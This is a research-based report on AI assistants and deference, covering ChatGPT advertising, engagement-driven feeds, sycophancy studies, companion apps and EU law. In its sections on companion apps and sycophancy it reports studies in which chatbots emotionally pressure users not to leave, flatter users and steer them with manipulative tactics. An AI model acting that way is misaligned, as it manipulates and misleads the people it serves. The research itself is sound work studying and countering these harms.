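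Google, by contrast, allows ads in some markets within AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, as well as above and below them. Southern (2026) reports in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* that clothing and electronics attract most of the ads in Google's AI answers.

In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), who are researchers outside OpenAI, examine who gets the ads. They and Ro Encarnación set up 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The accounts had more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers.

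Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income. At that rate, the odds would be little more than a third as high in a neighbourhood where the median income was $50,000 higher. The audit doesn't show why, and it doesn't show that OpenAI or its advertisers target poorer people. The researchers found no significant difference by race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. The income gap may be wider among real users, because people who can afford a more expensive plan avoid the ads.

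### Ads that sell less than search ads

So far, ads in ChatGPT have been a weak way to sell. Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze followed 1,898 online shops as OpenAI introduced the ads country by country, using the European Union, which had none until late August, for comparison. In the United States, shops earned an average of $0.89 per visit from ChatGPT ads, against $2.45 from Google search ads (Rijo, 2026). To match the return on Google, an advertiser would have to pay about $0.26 per click on a ChatGPT ad, but the largest advertiser whose costs are public paid $1.72.

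Poor matching of ads to topics may be part of the reason. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that the ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate, but problems arose after people clicked. People may also use ChatGPT before they are ready to buy. Unpaid links from ChatGPT also bring shops only modest revenue, according to Kaiser and Schulze's earlier paper, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*. Frankfurt School's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* (2026) reports that these links do best for complex products that people need to research, and lag behind most other channels for simple ones.

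The ads may also have lost ChatGPT some goodwill. OpenAI said in March that it saw no effect on its measures of consumer trust. But Kaiser and Schulze estimate that visits to shops through unpaid ChatGPT links fell by 6% to 8% when ads arrived. Users may have grown warier of its suggestions, or some may have clicked an ad instead of an unpaid link. Those who still came through unpaid links bought as often as before.

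An assistant's own recommendations have a clearer effect on where people go. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked people's conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants to their later visits to 20 large retailers. Both work for Scrunch AI, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. They looked at people who hadn't visited a retailer in the past week and whose assistant had mentioned it before they did. After an answer that named a specific product there, 2.07% of them opened that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in earlier weeks.

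That is about a hundredfold increase, but about 98 in 100 answers still led to no such visit. The figure isn't comparable with the 61% in the e-book experiment, where everyone had to choose a book. It also doesn't count purchases, and some of these shoppers may already have been leaning towards the product. People looked at two or more products in 31% of these visits, compared with 26% of their other visits to the shop. They seem to use the assistant to decide what to look at first, and then carry on comparing.

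Only 11% of visits after a recommendation came through the assistant's own link. Most of the others followed a web search, often for the product's name, so the shop would have credited the search engine. If ads in ChatGPT work the same way, revenue per click understates their value, though the study covered answers, not ads.

A place in the answer could therefore be worth more to a seller than an ad slot beneath it, and OpenAI has a reason to want the money. According to Kaiser and Schulze, ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, while running the model costs about $5. OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply ad revenue of about $40 per free user. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising is central to the business.

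OpenAI has already changed other advertising rules. In February it said that ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health. By August it was accepting some health and finance ads and had revised its rules four times since March, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Accepting health ads doesn't necessarily mean showing them beside conversations about illness, and none of these changes altered the rule on answers.

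Anyone can see that the ads are separate from the answers, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether an advertiser's money affects which products the answers name, because a product can be named just because it is good or well known. Salvi and colleagues note that auditors would need access to the system's objectives and logs, which the company controls.

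## How can products built to hold attention make use of deference?

A product that earns money from attention can profit if people let it decide what they watch next, or if they like its advice enough to come back. Experiments show that some designs keep people watching, chatting or wanting to return, but there is much less evidence that these designs make people defer more.

### Feeds that choose the next item

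When a video app has autoplay, it chooses the next video and starts it unless the viewer stops it, so the viewer only has to decide when to leave. The app's choice is automated advice, because the viewer can skip it. Someone who lets the video play may have decided that the app chooses well, or may just not have got round to stopping it, like an operator who watches a machine and fails to step in.

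Recommenders, the programs that choose which items to show, learn from what people do. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether someone would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). If people linger over posts that annoy them, a recommender trained this way will show them more of those posts, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

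Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this can go wrong even at a company that only wants to please its users. They compare the company to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host sees only what the guests ate, and can't tell whether they loved the chips or were hoping the host would take the bowl away.

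Their model splits a viewer into two sides with inconsistent preferences. The reflective side wants to watch for a while and then do something else. The impulsive side reacts only to the current video, and if that video hooks it, the viewer goes on to the next one whatever the reflective side wants. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the value of a video while the viewer still wants to watch.
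- *W* is the value of what the viewer could otherwise do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the viewer still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive side.

On average, for a viewer who opens the app,

videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos the viewer wanted. The second covers the overrun, when each video leaves the viewer worse off by *W*. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so the viewer wants ten videos on average.

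| Chance that a video hooks the viewer (*p*) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the viewer foresees that the harm from the overrun would outweigh the value of the videos, and stays away. In the earlier rows, a company that measures only viewing would think its changes were working. It would see the same rise from 10 to 19 videos if the videos became so interesting that the viewer wanted to watch 19, but the net benefit would then be 19 instead of 1.

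More gripping videos can be better for the viewer, up to a point. If the value of a video rose steadily from 2 to 3 as *p* rose from 0 to 1, the viewer's net benefit would rise from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when *p* is about 0.68, and then fall.

### Habit and self-control

The model shows what could happen, but it isn't evidence about any real app. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a 2020 randomised experiment that looked for this conflict between impulse and reflection in how about 2,000 American adults used platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. A temporary incentive to cut down reduced use even after it ended, which suggests that some of the use was habit. Letting people limit their own future screen time also reduced use substantially, which suggests that they had been using the apps more than they wanted to.

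People also seemed partly unaware of their self-control problems. Unlike the viewer in the model, who knows when to stay away, someone like that might keep opening an app after it is no longer worth the time.

The Hamilton Project (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. These figures imply that participants used social media for about two and a half hours a day, mostly for reasons other than poor self-control. The estimate depends on an economic model as well as the experiment, and it describes the apps of 2020. In an interview for Woods and Vanek Smith's *How much phone time is too much phone time*, Song said that social media adds "tremendous value" to people's lives and is neither all good nor all bad.

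The experiment is evidence of habit and weak self-control, but it doesn't show whether people trust the feed's choices. Opening an app out of habit isn't deference, because nobody has advised the person to open it.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues came closer to testing those choices. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 Twitter users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

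According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. But users rated the tweets it selected only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The extra time therefore doesn't seem to reflect much extra satisfaction. The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger, by 0.47 standard deviations.

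The researchers also simulated a third feed, using the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility between political camps, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided.

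Nobody used this third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed on it as long. The feed also drew on only about 20 tweets per person, roughly half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. A recommender with millions of tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps that offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of support respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, a language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving.

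On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and others that the chatbot would suffer if left alone. None of the replies on the sixth app, a well-being app called Flourish, did this, so the rate across all six apps is 31.2%.

These rates cover only the times when users said goodbye. In three sets of real chats that the researchers examined, people did so in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations. If users of the five apps said goodbye as often, they would face this kind of pressure in about 4% to 9% of their conversations.

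De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 |
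| Pretending to hold the user back physically | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claim that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper describes the largest effect as an increase of up to 14 times, but that is only about three extra messages and 82 extra seconds, because people hardly ever continued after a neutral goodbye. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so some may have been in no hurry to leave. People who need to be somewhere else might be harder to delay.

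People who stayed were not deferring to advice. Among people in a coded sample who replied to the pressure, about 75% repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. The hint worked just as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

The hint held people longest and also seems to do a company the least harm. In another experiment, people who read a reply that used physical restraint or claimed need said they were more likely to stop using the app than people who read a neutral goodbye. The hint had no such effect, although people saw it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The study doesn't establish whether companies write these tactics into their apps or the chatbots pick them up in training.

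### Agreement that earns trust

A chatbot can also hold attention through sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user, such as telling someone who has treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which, according to other Reddit users, the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human figure is zero only because the researchers chose posts on which people had ruled against the poster.

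They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the approving chatbot felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. In this experiment and one with imagined conflicts, people also trusted the approving chatbot 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

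These are intentions, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone came back. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people disliking the critical one. In another of the experiments, people trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them about as much as the same reply labelled as a human's.

Agreement can increase trust without improving the advice. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person gets 70 right and a machine 90, and if their errors are independent they agree on 66. A chatbot that agrees with the person on all 100 gets only 70 right. Someone who later learns the right answers will prefer the machine, but someone who never does, and judges advice by how sensible it seems, may well prefer the chatbot. People who ask about their relationships usually never learn the right answers. Cheng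 and colleagues found that participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they may have mistaken its agreement for an independent opinion.

Developers can make chatbots sycophantic without intending to, because they train them partly on people's ratings of the answers. If the raters like being agreed with, the training rewards agreement. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened, but their experiments tested what people prefer, not how companies train their models. Their explanation is consistent with Anthropic's finding that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with a potential for disempowerment.

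Companies also have reasons to limit flattery. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 BBC report about the withdrawal of an update that had made ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, some users wrote that they could no longer trust the chatbot's judgement, while others defended its affirming style. Only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a problem with trust.

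### Does agreement lead to deference?

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral chatbot. In a study of 1,364 adults, participants either discussed personal matters for three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep, where agreement could do harm.

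People who had the agreeable chatbot showed a weaker preference for asking friends and family instead of the chatbot than people who had the neutral one. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice. But in a separate study with 391 people, the agreeable chatbot scored no better than the neutral one for practical advice and new perspectives.

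People who intend to act on a chatbot's advice may not be deferring to it. If someone wants to end a friendship and the chatbot agrees, acting on its advice means doing what they already wanted to do. Agreement would lead to deference if the trust it earned carried over to a later question, on which the chatbot contradicted the person or favoured a sponsor. That is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it.

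*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) counted messages that asked an AI for a verdict, a decision or a ready-made script on a personal matter, instead of help with thinking it through. Among more than 95,000 messages from what appears to be the same three-week trial, these requests made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeable chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one.

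Agreement can't be the whole reason, since a chatbot that argued with people had the same effect. People may have asked for more verdicts because both chatbots took sides. The difference was small, about one extra request per 100 messages, and showed no sign of growing over the three weeks.

In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they were facing with a partner labelled as an AI or a human. Requests for a verdict made up 20.0% of messages to the "AI" and 11.1% to the "human". Both partners were language models, but the researchers told the "human" one to behave like a person, so the label may not explain the whole gap. The result suggests that people hand more of a decision to an AI than to a stranger, although people who ask for a verdict may not accept it.

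Cheng and colleagues also analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers. Among each person's messages on personal matters, the odds that a message contained such a request rose by about 40% a year, though these requests did not grow as a share of all messages. After seeing an analysis of their own chats, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. The 23 resemble the viewer who watches more videos than they want, but seeing the analysis may have made them more critical of their use.

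### When holding attention serves the user

People can have good reasons to choose an agreeable chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues report that when 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day can get it from an agreeable chatbot without deferring to it.

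The comfort may make people less satisfied with their real-life social contact. In the three-week study, people who used the agreeable chatbot rated that satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with other people, and the chatbot's style made no difference to their emotional well-being.

The effects of heavy chatbot use are unclear. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but loneliness may have led them to use it more.

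Companies often say that they aim for long-term satisfaction rather than time spent. They can pursue this by tracking whether people keep coming back, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms test their rankings for this. Return visits are a better measure than clicks, because people eventually leave a product that wastes their time. But in the video example, the viewer keeps coming back until *p* passes 0.9, by which point nine tenths of the benefit is gone. Return visits could be an even worse measure for a sycophantic chatbot, because the agreement that distorts people's judgement also makes them want to return.

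## Which designs make people check advice more carefully?

The most promising designs make wrong answers easier to recognise, for example by putting sources next to each answer. Designs that only make people hesitate tend to make them reject good advice too, which can do more harm than good if the assistant is usually right.

Suppose a design helps people get more answers right when the advice is wrong, but fewer when it is right. Overall accuracy then rises only if

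share of advice that is wrong > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

A design's gain is the number of extra right answers per 100 cases of wrong advice, and its loss is the number of right answers lost per 100 cases of right advice. A design with a gain of 20 and a loss of 5 raises accuracy only if more than 20% of the advice is wrong. Researchers often make a quarter or half of the advice wrong, so a design that raises accuracy in the laboratory can lower it with a chatbot that is wrong one time in 20. The design can still be worthwhile at a lower error rate if accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one.

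### Explanations and sources

The early experiments on explanations predate today's chatbots. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), groups of about 100 people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone got 82% right, and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence got 89% right. Those who also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted got 88%, because the highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

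Explanations may fail to make people check advice more carefully because they don't save people any work. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time, and some people also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

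Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but had no clear effect in smaller ones. It also raised accuracy in the largest mazes, so people weren't just rejecting more advice. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

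A chatbot's mistakes are rarely as obvious as a route that goes through a wall. The nearest equivalent is an explanation that contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found contradictions in only three of the 12 wrong explanations they used. One included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures that put the share at about half.

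Kim and colleagues gave 308 people GPT-4o's answers to eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. This appears to be the experiment on fluent explanations described earlier.

| What came with the answer | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 64 seconds |
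| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 82 seconds |

People followed answers shown on their own more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided. The wrong answer was often the one people would have guessed themselves.

Explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers (overreliance), but they reduced the rejection of correct answers (underreliance) by more. On these figures, adding an explanation to a bare answer raises accuracy unless the chatbot is wrong more than about 70% of the time. Adding sources to the explanation reduced both kinds of error but added about 18 seconds per question. Sources without an explanation protected people best from wrong answers, but they produce higher accuracy than an explanation alone only if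 more than about 25% of answers are wrong.

When people had a source, they opened it only 22% to 28% of the time. Some said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, so links that don't support the answer could mislead them.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept advice. The best-known experiment is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people tried to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals. A simulated AI identified it 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

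When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who chose the ingredient it suggested from 64% to 48% and raised the share who found the right one from 8% to 27%. People without AI found the right one 49% of the time. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly.

Across all the meals, however, accuracy was 57% with forcing and 56% without it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. If forcing adds 19 points when the AI is wrong and takes away 5 when it is right, it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The 5-point loss could be due to chance, but even a 2-point loss would put the threshold at about 10%.

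The forcing designs mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy hard thinking. Their acceptance of the AI's wrong ingredient suggestions fell from 77% with the ordinary designs to 57% with the forcing ones. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. But people with a high need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others rated them about the same.

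Tests with language models have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final judgement, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some both sets, and some neither.

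According to the paper's summary, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But people who answered them did significantly better than those who answered the what-if questions, and not significantly better than those who had no questions. After statistical adjustment, people who answered the questions about assumptions were less likely to judge the work correctly than those who had no questions. Underreliance did not differ significantly between the groups. People rated the version with both sets of questions as the most helpful, although it made them no more accurate.

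Forcing people to respond to warnings also had no significant benefit over letting them dismiss the warnings in an experiment on steering. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip to Paris and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and lopsided praise for one hotel. Without protection, people went along with 71.7% of the steered suggestions. This fell to 53.7% when a separate program showed warnings they could dismiss. When they had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, they went along with 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other results. People may have treated the reply as a chore.

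Reviews disagree about whether forcing helps in general. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that help people rely on AI appropriately, while *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

### Saying how sure the system is

A chatbot can also tell people when to be careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a test in which 397 people answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. The researchers made the advice right half the time. The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from GPT-4o's advice.

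| Form of the advice | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with explanation | 66% | 56% |
| The same, with a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| The same, with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Explanation that only implied the answer | 58% | 37% |

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between the two errors, but it didn't do so in a second task, where people estimated the number of objects in a picture. No version significantly raised accuracy in either task. Each person saw the reminder only four times, and people may soon stop reading it if it appears under every answer.

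Highlighting made people more cautious about both right and wrong advice, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. The highlights marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger colour below 37%. That probability measures how predictable a word was, not how likely the claim is to be true. For example, a model can split its probability between "big" and "large" in a true sentence, yet give a high probability to a false date.

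Expressing uncertainty in plain words may work better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the wording.

Phrases that express uncertainty help only if the system uses them for the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. An assistant that is right 98.8% of the time could attach "98.8% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, without helping anyone decide which answers to check.

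In the earlier car-parts example, an assistant that was wrong 12 times in 1,000 wasn't worth checking, and its mistakes cost the driver $2,400. Suppose it now marks 100 answers as doubtful, including 10 of the 12 mistakes. Checking only those 100 answers costs $200 and catches eight of the 10 mistakes, so the total cost falls to $1,000. If it marked answers at random, checking 100 would catch about one mistake and save nothing.

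The system that Bansal and colleagues used made seven of its eight errors on the 25 reviews where it was least confident. Ibrahim and colleagues note that such reliable estimates of uncertainty are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

Another approach is to give people the evidence and let them draw the conclusion. The version of GPT-4o's advice that only implied an answer comes close to this. It protected people from wrong advice on logic problems, but may also have led them to miss some right answers. In the estimation task, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many didn't. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and people spent much longer on the task.

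Showing evidence alongside the answer, as Kim and colleagues did with sources, avoids much of that loss. Questions can also direct attention to the evidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions prompting people to reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims. The e-book experiment suggests that the effect of these designs depends on who selects the evidence.

### Training and accountability

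Training can teach people where a system tends to go wrong. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses helped people work with it better in a control task. Similar evidence is scarce because few studies give participants feedback on whether their answers were right, as Berger and colleagues note.

Training people to recognise manipulation has had weaker results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues explained five tactics to some participants before the conversation and had half of them write an example. Both trained groups followed about 60% of the steered suggestions, while people without training followed about 72%. With only 30 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also cite five studies of 7,286 people in which training helped people identify emotional manipulation. The training didn't help them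 tell true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

Accountability had no reliable effect on checking in the earlier experiments with pilots and with AI-based hiring, although it should give people more reason to avoid errors. Financial incentives work somewhat better. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved, and overreliance was lower with the larger payment. Pay combined with feedback also led people to override a wrong chatbot more often in the puzzle experiments.

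People paid for right answers lose as much by following a wrong recommendation as by overriding a right one, but a manager or a court may not treat the two errors equally. An employee can blame the system for a wrong recommendation they followed, but not for a right one they overrode. Holding employees accountable could therefore make them defer more. An employer could reduce this risk by reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations as well as the overrides.

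### A shopping assistant, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help choose a vacuum cleaner. A design based on these findings could work as follows:

1. The chatbot decides whether to slow the user down at all. It answers a spelling question immediately and saves the other steps for choices that are expensive or hard to undo. This keeps the effort of checking in proportion to the possible loss.
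2. It asks what matters most to the user and which model they would pick now, with a button to skip the question. People who form a view first have something to compare the advice with. Asking only for a budget wouldn't achieve this.
3. It shows several models in a table with the same rows for each, such as price, battery life, noise and the most common complaint. Each figure links to the passage it came from. This makes checking cheap, and an empty cell shows where information is missing, much as the wall showed a wrong route in the mazes.
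4. It then recommends a model and gives the best reason not to buy it. If it is unsure, it also makes the case for the runner-up. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar, and people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, although their overall accuracy didn't improve.
5. It marks only the doubtful figures, for example where two tests disagree about the battery. This directs the user's attention to the likeliest errors.
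6. A month later, it asks whether the vacuum cleaner was a good choice and shows how often its recommendations have worked out for similar buyers. Feedback like this lets people learn how far to trust it.

If steps 2 to 5 take an extra minute and the user values their time at $12 an hour, the steps cost 20 cents per purchase. They are worth it if they prevent a $30 mistake more than once in 150 purchases.

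These steps were tested in separate experiments, and their benefits may not add together, as Ghosh and colleagues found when they combined two sets of questions. The four main experiments with language models also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with errors the researchers had planned. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the extra effort of checking is harder to justify. A provider could test the whole design by showing volunteers a few bad recommendations among good ones, then counting how many bad ones they accept and how many good ones they reject.

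### Who has a reason to build it?

A provider that earns money from sales or attention has reasons to leave out most of these steps. The dismissable warnings in the Paris experiment reduced steered choices by a quarter, so a provider paid for each steered choice would lose a quarter of that income. Better answers can also reduce use, which a company that measures success by the number of messages would count as a failure. Kim and colleagues found that people wanted to ask a follow-up question after 71% of correct answers given alone, but after only 13% of correct answers given with an explanation and sources.

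Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist designs that make them think harder, so even a provider with no sponsors may hesitate to use them. A company has more reason to use these designs if its customers would notice the errors and leave.

Stated uncertainty works only if the provider is honest. A dishonest provider could have its chatbot express doubts only about products that nobody has paid to promote. It could also choose flattering sources, leave a cheaper product out of a comparison table, or publish a misleading record of past recommendations.

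Users can do some checking without the provider's help. They can write down a first choice before asking, open a source, or ask for a table, which can defeat sponsored recommendations. They can also ask another company's assistant the same question without mentioning the first answer. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the measures that help, although two assistants may make the same mistake.

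An independent tool can watch for manipulation while the user gets on with the task. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one that appears as a cartoon dog and barks when a separate model detects a manipulative reply. Its warnings reduced bad choices. Half of the people without protection chose a hotel that was more expensive and lower-rated than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got warnings they could dismiss.

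The dog also gave warnings too often. People in that group got about 13 warnings in 28 replies, and roughly a third came where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Frequent false alarms could teach people to ignore it. The researchers measured how often people followed steered suggestions, but not whether the warnings also made them less likely to follow good ones. Because the tool reads only the conversation, it can detect lopsided praise for one vacuum cleaner, but not that the chatbot left out a cheaper one.

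## What does the law require of automated advisers and the people who follow them?

EU law already limits important decisions that a machine makes alone, but the AI Act's rules on human oversight don't apply until December 2027. An assistant that praises a sponsored product without disclosing the sponsorship probably breaks consumer law in both the EU and the United States. Neither has a general rule that an assistant must put its user's interests first.

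### A person who approves everything

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, bans decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 covers the automatic refusal of an online loan application, for example, but not a suggested playlist.

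In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a person reviewing an automated decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. Under this reading, a bank could not avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 (SCHUFA) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, which would not fully explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. Under that view, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, since the bank didn't know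 how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation and that a complex formula isn't enough.

The SCHUFA ruling makes a legal duty depend on how far people defer to an automated score, but the court did not say how often they must follow the score for the duty to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. That is strong evidence of deference but not proof, because the bank might have refused many of the same applicants without the score. A better test would have loan officers judge some applications without seeing the score, then compare their decisions with those made using it. Lenders could also override the score more often to weaken the case that they draw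 strongly on it, even if this made their decisions worse.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. Member states agreed their position on the wider package that includes this proposal on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the existing text still applies.

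### The duty to watch for automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk systems include software that scores borrowers, screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims, but not ordinary shopping assistants.

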